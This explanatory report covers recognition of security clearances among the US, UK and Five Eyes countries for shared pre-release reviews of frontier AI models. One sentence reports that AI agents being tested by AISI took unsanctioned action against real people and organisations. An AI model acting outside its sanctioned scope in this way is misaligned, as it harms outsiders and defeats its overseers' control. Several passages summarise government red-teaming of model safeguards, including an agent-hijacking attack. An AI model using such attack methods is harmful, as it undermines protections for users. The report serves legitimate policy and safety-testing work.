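# Recognising security clearances among the US, UK and other Five Eyes countries for shared review of AI models

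## Clearances, classified information and the government bodies that review AI models

A security clearance is a government's finding that it can trust a person with classified information up to a stated level. Each government makes that finding for itself, and a clearance from one country is not automatically valid in another. Allied governments have dealt with this problem for decades in defence and intelligence work. It now also affects work on artificial intelligence, because several governments test the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models, before their developers release them, and testers in one country sometimes want to see what testers in another have seen.

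Most of what these bodies want to see is not public. It may be the unreleased model, a description of its safeguards detailed enough to help someone defeat them, the company's internal test results, or a government's own findings about how much the model would help a hacker. All of this is confidential model evidence, with "confidential" used in its everyday sense. CONFIDENTIAL in capitals is the lowest of the three US classification levels, and a company's test results may not be classified at all.

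If an official in London asks to read evidence held in Washington, the US government has to decide whether to accept that the official is trustworthy and, separately, whether the British government may have the evidence. It can trust the official and still withhold the evidence.

### Information, people and need to know

Classification applies to information. In the United States, information is classified when an official determines, under a presidential order or the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, that it needs protection from unauthorised disclosure. Under the presidential order, the official also marks it CONFIDENTIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET, according to how much damage disclosure could do. Britain uses OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. The marking stays with the document regardless of who holds it.

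Before someone gets a security clearance, investigators look into their history, finances and foreign ties. An adjudicator then weighs the findings and decides whether the person is eligible for access to classified information, and up to what level. The British system is called National Security Vetting, and its main clearances are Security Check and Developed Vetting. The formal US term for a clearance is "national security eligibility", and a clearance gives a person only that eligibility. To see a particular document, they must also have a need to know, meaning that their work gives them a reason to see it.

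People with a security clearance must also need classified information for their work before they can see it, a requirement called need to know. For example, a naval logistics officer with a TOP SECRET clearance might ask a colleague in another agency for a SECRET report on how a new AI model performed in hacking tests. Her clearance is a level above the report and nobody doubts her loyalty, but the colleague refuses because she can order spare parts without knowing how the model did. If she moved to a team that defends naval networks, she might be given the report without anyone reopening her clearance. When a US agency withdraws someone's access only because their need to know has changed, the withdrawal does not count as a denial or revocation of eligibility and is not held against them.

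The Five Eyes are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Their intelligence partnership grew out of a signals-intelligence agreement that the US and UK signed in 1946. The five countries share a great deal of secret material, but they have no common security clearance and no joint body that vets people on behalf of all five. Each government vets its own people and, where an agreement allows, vouches for them to the others.

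### The two senses of reciprocity

Clearance reciprocity usually means that one body accepts a clearance granted by another, which may be in a different country. In US rules, the term covers only acceptance between US agencies. A British official who reads that reciprocity is mandatory in the US may therefore wrongly conclude that US agencies must accept British clearances.

The American sense of "reciprocity" comes from a domestic problem. US agencies often refused to accept one another's clearances and repeated investigations that another agency had already completed, which the Federation of American Scientists (2018) counted among the most frustrating features of the clearance system. In November 2018 the Director of National Intelligence, who sets clearance policy for the whole executive branch as Security Executive Agent, issued *Reciprocity of Background Investigations and National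 Security Adjudications* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2018), generally known as Security Executive Agent Directive 7, to address the problem.

Under Directive 7, an agency that takes on someone with an existing clearance first looks them up in the government's clearance databases. If it finds an eligibility decision at the same level or higher, it must accept that decision. It may not ask for a new SF-86 (the personal-history questionnaire that starts a US investigation), adjudicate the old file again or open new checks. It has five business days to decide. If two agencies disagree, the Security Executive Agent settles the matter, and the directive gives the individual no right to take it to court.

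The exceptions are wide enough to matter. An agency need not accept a clearance if:

- new information suggests that the person may no longer qualify;
- the last investigation is more than seven years old (the agency may accept it anyway, but must then start a reinvestigation at once);
- the original adjudicator recorded the decision with an exception, meaning that the person fell short of the normal standard in some respect;
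- the person needs access to specially compartmented material and falls under the Bond Amendment, a statutory bar that applies to, among others, people who have served a year or more in prison;
- the Security Executive Agent has approved extra requirements for that agency;
- the eligibility was temporary, limited or for one occasion only;
- the eligibility currently stands denied, revoked or suspended.

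An agency that requires a polygraph may also insist on one before its final decision, and the wait does not count towards the five days.

The rule is stricter on agencies for visits and exchanges of information. If an employee of one agency with current access visits another for a meeting, the host must accept the clearance however old the investigation is, and may not ask for updated personal details. This provision would normally cover a Commerce Department scientist going to an intelligence agency for a briefing on a model. It does not cover interim clearances, or people on secondment or in a task force, so a standing joint review team would be subject to the ordinary rule and all its exceptions.

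The Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), an association with many contractors among its members, complained in 2022 that the directive left agencies too much room for interpretation. It found that some intelligence agencies refused people because a reinvestigation was unfinished, even when nobody had reported anything against them. Others adjudicated one investigation twice to the same standard, once for TOP SECRET access and again soon afterwards for compartmented intelligence. Contractors lose money while their staff wait, so INSA had an interest in the complaint, but its examples are specific. The Department of Commerce's *Investigative Reciprocity* shows a hint of the same looseness, telling staff that a new employer "may accept" an earlier adjudication, where the directive uses "shall".

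Directive 7 does not require US agencies to accept foreign clearances. It binds agencies of the US executive branch to accept decisions made by bodies that US law, a presidential order or the Security Executive Agent has authorised to make them, and Britain's vetting service is not one of these. The directive does not mention foreign clearances, even to exclude them, so the US government is free to accept a British clearance by some other route. Such routes exist, chiefly agreements under which one government gives another a formal security assurance about a named person. But an AISI researcher cannot use Directive 7 to request a decision within five days. American agencies have been inconsistent in accepting each other's clearances even under a binding rule, which is a reason to expect less from any cross-border arrangement without one.

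### Who reviews AI models for the two governments

The UK's reviewer is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023. It reports more than 100 technical staff, £66 million in funding a year and access to leading models before their release. AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the Prime Minister broke up that department and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The same announcement assigned security vetting to a new OneGov Delivery Agency within the Cabinet Office family. The Cabinet Office also contains the UK National Security Authority, which is responsible for classified information exchanged with other countries. Model testing, security vetting and classified exchanges with other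 governments therefore now formally sit within the same group of bodies. It is too early to tell whether this has made any of the work quicker.

AISI has no legal power to demand a model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of such powers among ten gaps in British AI safety law. The committee pointed out that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to a model before release. A statute might not fully solve this, since most developers of the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States or China, beyond British jurisdiction.

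The arrangement proved fragile in September 2026, when the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the companies restored access after 17 days. By 12 October AISI was evaluating the latest models again, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Neither account suggests that US officials doubted the British reviewers' trustworthiness. The dispute was about who should see the models and when, so even full mutual recognition of clearances would not have shortened it.

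AISI's nearest American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called US CAISI here because Canada's AI safety institute has the same initials. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, and it tests models before release for risks involving cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It tests them under voluntary agreements with the developers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), so it too depends on the companies' consent. In June 2026 it had no statute of its own. A House committee advanced a bill that month to put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but a committee vote is an early step in Congress.

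Its position has since become less clear. In November the Associated Press reported on a Commerce Department division called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which appears to be US CAISI under a new name. Officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *AP sources* (2026), the version published by PBS News. The centre also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), ABC News' version of the same story. The loss of published research may matter most to a British institute looking for a partner, because allies must now ask for findings that the centre once put on its public website.

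The third reviewer is the US National Security Agency, part of the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). The agency intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. It is unrelated to the UK National Security Authority, which has the same initials. Its formal role in AI review began in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order puts the agency's director in charge of deciding, with the help of a classified benchmarking process, which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to need special handling. It creates no power to demand a model and expressly rules out a licensing requirement. A further order and an accord with the industry followed on 29 September. That day, the vice president praised the administration's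 preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

All three bodies see models because developers agree to show them. A developer's agreement to show a model to one government does not permit that government to pass the evidence to another, and a developer that objects can share less next time. The bodies differ more in how secret their work is. The National Security Agency's benchmarking is classified by design, while US CAISI belongs to a civilian standards agency and AISI still publishes some of its evaluations. An AISI researcher who wants to compare findings on a model with both American bodies could face quite different paperwork for each.

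### What a shared review has to settle

This researcher might hold a British clearance and want to study the National Security Agency's test results for an unreleased American model, along with the developer's own account of its safeguards. Whether she can see them depends on four questions.

1. **Does the evidence need a clearance?** The agency's results probably do. The developer's account may be a trade secret that no government has classified, in which case a nondisclosure agreement and the company's permission could be enough.

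2. **Will the US government accept her clearance?** It did not grant it, and Directive 7 does not oblige any agency to honour it. Her own government has to give an assurance about her, by name and level, through a channel that Washington recognises.

3. **May the information go to the United Kingdom?** This takes a foreign disclosure decision, which is a decision by the US government to release these particular results to this particular ally. If part of the material came from the developer or from a third country on terms that restrict its onward release, that party must agree as well, a rule known as originator consent.

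4. **Is there an approved place to do the work?** Classified papers need a secure room, and classified files need computers that the owner of the information accepts for that level. If she wants to rerun the tests instead of reading about them, those computers must also be powerful enough to run a frontier model, and an ordinary secure reading room will not have them.

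## Deciding whether a shared review needs clearances at all

Whether a shared review needs clearances depends on what the reviewers want to see. British and American evaluators have worked together on unreleased models since 2024, and the public accounts of that work do not mention clearances. But in June 2026 the US president ordered agencies to build classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and an ally can see those tests only through people whose clearances the US accepts. A review team can avoid much unnecessary vetting by listing each item it wants, such as the model, the test questions and the results, and finding out who controls it.

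The evidence falls into three kinds: company secrets a developer shares under contract, unclassified material under export control, and material a government has classified.

### Company secrets shared under contract

An unreleased model and the developer's notes on how its safeguards work are normally trade secrets. Unless a government has classified them, the law does not require reviewers to hold a clearance to see them. The developer usually grants access through a contract with the reviewer's institute, and the reviewer must follow the contract's limits on copying, publishing and sharing the material. A developer could insist on cleared staff, but that would be a contract term, which it could drop.

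The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles, and not every role requires vetting, according to its recruitment page. A Security Check usually requires at least two years of recent UK residence, and Developed Vetting at least ten. A Canadian engineer who moved to London last spring could therefore test a model under contract long before she would normally qualify for a Security Check. Requiring every member of a shared review to hold a clearance would exclude her from work that the law allows her to do.

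Developers also have reason to ask about the security of an institute's computers. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents that the AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. *Updates on AISI's work* records that AISI disclosed the incident and, in October, described changes to the security of its testing. Vetting researchers would do little to reduce the risk of such incidents.

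### Unclassified material under export control

Export controls can apply to unclassified material. They restrict what a company may send abroad, and US rules can also treat showing technology to a foreign national in the US as an export. According to the University of Surrey, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic in June 2026 from giving foreigners access to its two strongest models without a licence, then lifted the restriction on 1 July.

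Under a rule like that, an allied reviewer needs a licence or an exemption. A British clearance is no substitute, because the restriction depends on the reviewer's nationality, not on whether anyone trusts them. A developer that gave access without a licence or exemption would break the law even if the reviewer held Developed Vetting.

### Government-classified material

The law requires a recognised clearance only for access to classified evidence. That access also requires a need to know, a foreign disclosure decision and an approved place to work.

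A shared review may need clearances if it uses classified benchmarks or threat intelligence. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, and a government might classify a set of hacking tasks because it would show an adversary which weaknesses and techniques the government takes seriously. Testers who know from threat intelligence how a particular hacking group works, and where it gets stuck, can better judge whether a model would help it.

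Some of US CAISI's staff need intelligence of this sort. An advertisement on USAJOBS, the federal recruitment site, sought an offensive cyber specialist whose duties "require immediate access to classified intelligence". Applicants had to hold a current TS/SCI clearance, meaning TOP SECRET plus access to compartmented intelligence. FreshGovJobs lists what appears to be the same vacancy and names US CAISI as the employer. An advertisement on the Pharma Diversity Job Board for a lead biologist at US CAISI set the same clearance requirement and also required US citizenship. An AISI researcher without vetting could discuss a model's public test scores with whoever holds either post, but not the intelligence they use to judge how much the scores matter.

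An unclassified product can draw on classified knowledge, for example about nuclear weapons. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, on a classifier, a program that flags conversations about nuclear misuse. Anthropic said it runs the classifier on ordinary customer traffic and would share the approach with an industry body, so the approach is evidently not classified. The company also credited the government's "domain expertise" for part of the result. A British reviewer could test the classifier with the company's permission, but might need nuclear weapons information to find out whether it misses something a weapons designer would notice. Governments exchange that information only under separate agreements.

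### What British and American evaluators have shared since 2024

According to public accounts, joint work has mostly involved company secrets and the evaluators' own unpublished tests. The accounts don't mention clearances, but this is only weak evidence that nobody needed one, since a post about test scores would be unlikely to list the vetting of the people who ran the tests. However, the accounts are quite specific about what the evaluators received and from whom.

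The UK and US governments signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), their AI safety institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and explore staff exchanges. They would share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts", so each developer's contractual limits on sharing would still apply.

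The AI Security Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* adds that the institutes agreed to share model access. Neither the British summary nor the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* mentions this agreement. None of the three documents mentions clearances, but the British summary covers only the memorandum's "key elements", and the full text may contain security terms.

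US CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. NIST, the standards institute it belongs to, said CAISI planned to work closely with the British institute on feedback to the companies. That autumn, the two institutes ran their first joint test of an unreleased model, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* says that both institutes had access to Sonnet for a limited period before its release on 22 October and ran "separate but complementary tests". To test hacking ability, the US institute used 40 publicly available challenges and the UK institute used 47, of which 32 were private. Both tried to defeat the model's safeguards with public methods, and the UK institute also used private ones. The UK institute did not publish its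 findings on biology. NIST does not say whether the US testers saw those findings or the private challenges, and does not mention clearances.

The institutes did much the same in December 2024 with OpenAI's o1. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* records that this time experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the American side with its cyber tests. Intelligence agency staff would ordinarily hold clearances, but all 40 American challenges were again public, and NIST does not mention clearances or describe any of the work as classified.

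The o1 results also show why evaluators might want to see each other's questions. o1 solved 45% of the American challenges, compared with 35% for the next best model. On the easier British challenges, which NIST describes as "cybersecurity apprentice" level, it solved 36%, compared with 46% for the best comparison model. These results don't conflict, because the two sets cover different tasks. An American who wanted to know what o1 had failed at would need to see the private British challenges, and if those were unpublished but not classified, AISI's permission would be enough.

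In 2025 the developers shared much more than access to a model. From May that year AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company supplied:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not released;
- versions of its models with certain guardrails removed;
- its internal policy guidance on biological misuse;
- the written reasoning of the internal models that monitor conversations for danger;
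- the option of switching off particular protections during a test.

OpenAI also disabled the system that would have banned AISI's accounts. The two teams met roughly weekly, and AISI filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI gave US CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites for its user. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities and combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, in an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

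According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave both institutes early versions of its classifiers, along with models ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded. It also gave them details of the safeguards' architecture, a record of known vulnerabilities and direct access to the classifiers' scores. This material would be valuable to anyone who wanted to misuse the models. Anthropic describes the recipients as "trusted government red-teamers" (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) but does not explain how it decided to trust them.

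Anthropic made these arrangements under its "respective agreements" with the two institutes. NIST described the American work as "completed in partnership" with AISI, whose *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that it received non-public tools and safeguard details. Neither the companies nor the institutes mention clearances. Because each developer dealt with each institute directly, neither government had to obtain a company's secrets and then decide whether to release them to the other. This is probably the main reason the institutes and companies could work together so closely with so little formality.

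AISI's access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 followed the same pattern. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. It published its findings on its public website six days after Anthropic announced the model, although they could help an attacker choose a model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human about 20 hours. It did so in three of ten attempts. The evaluation does not give the terms of access or mention clearances.

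The two institutes worked together more closely in July 2026 to assess Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which had already released it and planned to let anyone download it. They published a single set of findings in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used both public and private tests, including The Last Ones, in which Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5.

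Kimi K3 was public, but the institutes compared it with American models whose safeguards had been disabled, a form of access that ordinary customers do not get. So even a joint report on a public Chinese model may depend on what American companies allow. The report does not mention clearances.

In May 2026 US CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that "support testing in classified environments", according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Evaluators from across the US government may take part. The announcement does not mention AISI or any other foreign institute. If an American team tests a model in a classified facility, AISI may still be able to test the same model under its own contract, but it will not automatically learn what the American team found.

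### The June 2026 order and its classified benchmarks

Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, made classified testing a standing part of American AI policy. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to set up two things.

The first was a "classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models", with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Before setting the threshold, the director of the National Security Agency must consult several officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Commerce Department, US CAISI's parent, has a consulting role in the wider programme, but the order does not require the director to consult it about the threshold. US CAISI, AISI's usual American partner, may therefore have little say in setting the threshold, which is the decision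 AISI would most like to understand.

The other was a voluntary framework for developers. Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model counts as a covered frontier model, and can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer then choose those partners together. The partners may get the model before the public does, which press reports often leave out when they describe the period as a 30-day review before release.

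The full text of the White House order does not mention the United Kingdom, the Five Eyes or allied governments in general. Its only possible reference to foreign states concerns theft by "adversaries". The order neither invites allies to take part nor forbids the government to share with them.

Two phrases in the order might cover AISI, but neither guarantees it access. The agencies are to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", and AISI's staff are researchers. However, the order creates no enforceable right, and a British researcher would still need a foreign disclosure decision to see a classified assessment. AISI might also count as a trusted partner, since the order does not define the term. But trusted partners are given early access to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, which seems to suit banks, utilities and security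 companies better than a foreign testing institute. Even if AISI qualified, the US government could have the model for up to 30 days before AISI got it. The White House asked for a similar sequence in September, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

The finished framework might show whether a shared review needs clearances, but the White House decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that in August it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner, and that the UK did not respond to requests for comment. Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know the thresholds, the models covered or the list of trusted partners. According to The Next Web, the benchmarks and the threshold are classified, but the framework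 itself is not. The US government could therefore show the framework to AISI without requiring clearances.

Commentators disagree about how voluntary the arrangement is. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls it voluntary "in form" and points to the new classified machinery behind it. Breaking Defense (2026) goes further, arguing that developers cannot opt out of the National Security Agency's assessments. The text partly supports that reading, because the instruction to build the benchmarks does not depend on a developer's consent. But before a model is released, the agency would normally need the developer to provide a copy.

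It matters more to an ally that developers learn the results only "as appropriate". AISI has obtained nearly everything it needed from the companies, but a company cannot pass on an assessment it has never seen, or release a classified one to AISI on its own authority. To get these assessments, AISI would have to go through the US government, using cleared people.

AISI may not need those assessments often. It built The Last Ones itself, and it could describe what Mythos Preview was capable of without American classified tests. Its own tests may be enough to judge how dangerous a model is. It needs the classified material to learn why the US government considers a model dangerous, or whether American testers have found something its own tests missed.

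### One cyber evaluation under several sets of rules

Suppose an American developer offers an unreleased model for a joint cyber evaluation. AISI and US CAISI agree on 60 hacking tasks. Forty are public, 15 belong to AISI, and the National Security Agency contributes five from its classified benchmarks. AISI's 15 tasks are unclassified, but AISI keeps them private because a future model trained on them could score well without having the skill.

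| Item | Who controls it | What an AISI researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model, with safeguards switched off | The developer | Permission under AISI's contract, and a US licence if export controls apply |
| The 40 public tasks | Nobody | Nothing |
| AISI's 15 private tasks | AISI | AISI's own approval |
| The five classified tasks | The US government | A clearance the US accepts, a need to know, a foreign disclosure decision and an approved place |
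| Results on the 55 unclassified tasks | AISI, US CAISI and the developer, under their agreements | Permission to see or publish them |
| Results on the five classified tasks | The US government | The same as for the classified tasks, unless officials release a summary at a lower level |

The Canadian engineer without a clearance can do most of this work. She can run the model on the 55 unclassified tasks, study every step it took and discuss the results with her American counterparts, if the contracts and export controls allow it. American staff run the other five tasks in a classified facility.

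The team has to be careful that a combined score doesn't reveal the classified result. Suppose the model solves 30 public tasks, nine of AISI's and four of the classified ones. If the joint report gives the first two figures and an overall score of 43 out of 60, anyone can subtract 39 from 43 to get the classified result. US officials may be happy to release that number, but they should decide that before the report goes out. The detailed record of those four successes is more sensitive, because it would show what the tasks were and how the model solved them.

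AISI could ask US officials for an unclassified sentence saying whether the classified tasks changed their view of the model. The engineer could read that without a clearance. If AISI needs to examine the four successes itself, it must send someone else and find out which British clearance the Americans will accept for material at that level.

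## Matching US clearances to UK vetting levels

A British Security Check (SC) roughly matches a US Secret clearance, and Developed Vetting (DV) roughly matches a Top Secret one. An evaluator handling an ordinary SECRET report on a model needs to know little more about levels. The match fails in less ordinary cases because Britain has no CONFIDENTIAL level, its lower checks do not count for allied classified material, and neither SC nor DV alone gives access to a US intelligence compartment.

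American vocabulary adds to the confusion because "Secret" is both a document marking and the name of the clearance needed to read it. Britain also marks documents SECRET but issues no clearance by that name, and the people who read them hold Security Check (SC) clearance.

### Levels of information

eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), which sets the US rules for contractors, defines information as CONFIDENTIAL if officials could reasonably expect its disclosure to cause damage to national security that they can identify or describe. Information is SECRET if the expected damage is serious, and TOP SECRET if it is exceptionally grave.

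The Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* describes SECRET and TOP SECRET much as the US does, but under the UK policy classification also depends on who is likely to want the information. OFFICIAL covers most government information, and its controls do not guarantee protection against a determined foreign intelligence service, while those for SECRET are designed to withstand capable state hackers. The two governments could therefore agree on how much harm a set of hacking tasks might do and still classify it differently.

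This table shows how Britain treats American material and which clearance a British reader needs to read it. The reader also needs all other required permissions, including a foreign disclosure decision for classified material.

| US marking | How the UK protects it | Clearance a British reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled unclassified information | At least as OFFICIAL; OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE is the nearest match | None |
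| CONFIDENTIAL | As SECRET | SC |
| SECRET | As SECRET | SC |
| TOP SECRET | As TOP SECRET | DV |
| TOP SECRET in an intelligence compartment | As TOP SECRET, plus the compartment's own rules | DV, plus separate approval for the compartment |

### British checks on people

The UK government's *National security vetting* sets out the levels below. The Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) is a pre-employment check, not a clearance. The Counter Terrorist Check (CTC), also called Level 1B, is a clearance, but it is meant to keep terrorists away from vulnerable people, places and information. Someone who truthfully says they have passed national security vetting may therefore hold only a CTC.

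| Level | Main checks | Access to UK material | Formal review | Latest official time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPSS | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | OFFICIAL; exceptionally, supervised SECRET with written authorisation | None listed | None; the employer does the check |
| CTC | BPSS, security questionnaire, employer's records, full criminal record, Security Service records | Posts near people, sites or information at risk from terrorists | 10 years | 25-day target (2022) |
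| SC | As for CTC, plus credit and financial history | SECRET; occasional supervised TOP SECRET | 10 years | 25-day target (2022); about a month (2021) |
| Enhanced SC | As for SC, plus an interview, a full review of finances and an internet questionnaire | SECRET, including codeword material; occasional controlled TOP SECRET | None listed | None published |
| DV | As for SC, plus an interview, a full review of finances and interviews with referees | TOP SECRET, including codeword material | 7 years | 95-day target (2022); three to six months (2021) |
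| Enhanced DV | As for DV, plus an interview with the applicant's supervisor and questions on family and travel | A very small number of posts that need more assurance than DV | None listed | None published |

The intervals are maximums, and a department can review someone earlier. Contractors face a review after five years for CTC and seven for SC if their company lacks a facility security clearance, which is government approval of its premises for classified work. The UK also has an Accreditation Check for aviation workers, which is not relevant to model reviews.

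The times in the table are old because the British government no longer publishes updates. The last detailed figures are in the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023). In November 2022, UK Security Vetting (UKSV), the main vetting provider, met its 25-day target in 36% of CTC and SC cases and its 95-day target in 54% of DV cases, up from 7% that April.

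The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2025) said in *United Kingdom Security Vetting* that UKSV had completed a recovery programme in April 2024 and was meeting all its targets. But when an MP asked for the average time at each level, his answer, *Vetting* (Jarvis, 2025), contained no numbers. In April 2026 another MP asked about the longest waits, and Jarvis (2026) replied in *Defence* that the government does not disclose detailed performance data. UKSV also reviews its targets regularly, so even if it meets them in 2026, they may not be 25 and 95 days.

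The best guide for planning is probably still the UK government's *Vetting process for accessing International Classified Information* (2021), which gives one month on average for SC and three to six months for DV. According to the same document, these are approximate minimums, and cases take longer if the applicant has not lived in the UK for long enough. Many AISI researchers come from abroad, so AISI should expect some slower cases.

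### American clearances

The US system has two main levels of eligibility, Secret and Top Secret. In addition to eligibility, people need approval to access Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), which is intelligence that an agency limits to a list of approved people. The Energy Department has its own clearances, L and Q, because it controls information about nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act calls the core of that information Restricted Data.

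| Level | Main checks | Access to US material | Review | Latest official time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Questionnaire, fingerprints, criminal, credit and government records; an interview if something needs explaining | CONFIDENTIAL and SECRET | Continuous vetting | 57 days for the investigation |
| Top Secret | As for Secret, plus an interview and enquiries among people who know the applicant | Up to TOP SECRET | Continuous vetting | 82 days for the investigation |
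| SCI access | A Top Secret investigation, approval by an intelligence agency and, at some agencies, a polygraph | Only the compartments approved for that person | Continuous vetting | No separate figure |
| Energy Department L | As for Secret | CONFIDENTIAL Restricted Data; other classified material up to SECRET | Continuous vetting | No separate figure |
| Energy Department Q | As for Top Secret | Restricted Data and other classified material up to TOP SECRET | Continuous vetting | No separate figure |

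For every row in the table, the person must also have a need to know and sign a nondisclosure agreement. The table omits the Limited Access Authorization, which lets a non-citizen see specified material up to SECRET, because it is not a clearance.

The 57 and 82 days are averages for April to June 2026 from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) by the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting across the US government. The council sorts cases by risk, and its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) includes Secret clearances in "moderate risk" and Top Secret ones in "high risk". Both groups also contain people who do not need a clearance, so the averages only approximate the times for Secret and Top Secret clearances.

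They also cover only the investigation, not the paperwork before it or the adjudication after it. ClearanceJobs, a trade news site, reported figures for contractors that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the main investigating agency, presented at an industry meeting in 2026:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
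| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

Adjudication now takes longer than the investigation at both levels. An outside expert employed by a contractor would probably face waits like these. US CAISI's own employees may wait less, since the council's government-wide figures for the whole process are lower.

These numbers are higher than earlier ones partly because officials now include every case in the average, whereas they used to leave out the slowest tenth. Under the old method, the whole process for a contractor's Secret clearance took 156 days, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). The rise from 156 to 197 days therefore does not show that the process slowed by 41 days.

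Official sources disagree on how long investigations take. For the fastest 90% of investigations, the council's main report gives 49 days for moderate-risk cases and 67 for high-risk ones, while its supplement for the same quarter gives 40 and 60. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found "significant data reliability issues". The figures are good enough to show that a Top Secret clearance takes months, but not for a review team to schedule a test around them.

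A US agency can make a preliminary determination from early checks, and the council says that about 80% of workers do not have to wait for the final decision before they start. A preliminary determination lets someone begin work but does not itself give them access to classified information. A new US CAISI employee may therefore work and attend meetings with AISI for months before they can open a classified result.

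### Comparing a dated clearance with continuous vetting

The two countries also keep clearances up to date differently. Britain sets a date by which each clearance must be formally reviewed. The US used to reinvestigate clearance holders periodically, but has largely replaced this with continuous vetting, in which automated systems check criminal, financial and other records for as long as the person holds a clearance. With a few exceptions, the investigating agency stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026.

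Comparing investigation dates can mislead a security officer. Suppose an American evaluator was last fully investigated in 2017. To a British officer, her clearance looks close to expiry, but it may be current because automated checks have found nothing that needs investigating. A British evaluator who got his SC in 2017 might have no formal review until 2027. He must report changes such as a new partner or an arrest, but an American officer used to continuous checks might still find ten years a long time. When one government asks the other about a named person, it therefore makes more sense to ask whether the clearance is valid now than how old the investigation is.

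### The British rule for allied material

The UK government's *International Classified Exchanges* (2020) allows British reviewers with SC to access other countries' classified information up to SECRET, and those with DV to access it up to TOP SECRET. No other British check, including BPSS and CTC, permits access to another country's material at CONFIDENTIAL or above. The 2021 guidance also excludes the aviation check. US arms-export rules give BPSS some recognition, but for a different purpose.

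The guidance does not mention the two enhanced levels here. Both add checks to an ordinary SC or DV, so an enhanced SC should presumably count as at least an SC. Treating it as more than that would be risky because, although an enhanced SC lets its holder see some British TOP SECRET material under controls, the rule for allied TOP SECRET material requires DV.

This British rule sets only what Britain requires before its own people can see material from an ally, and the US can ask for more.

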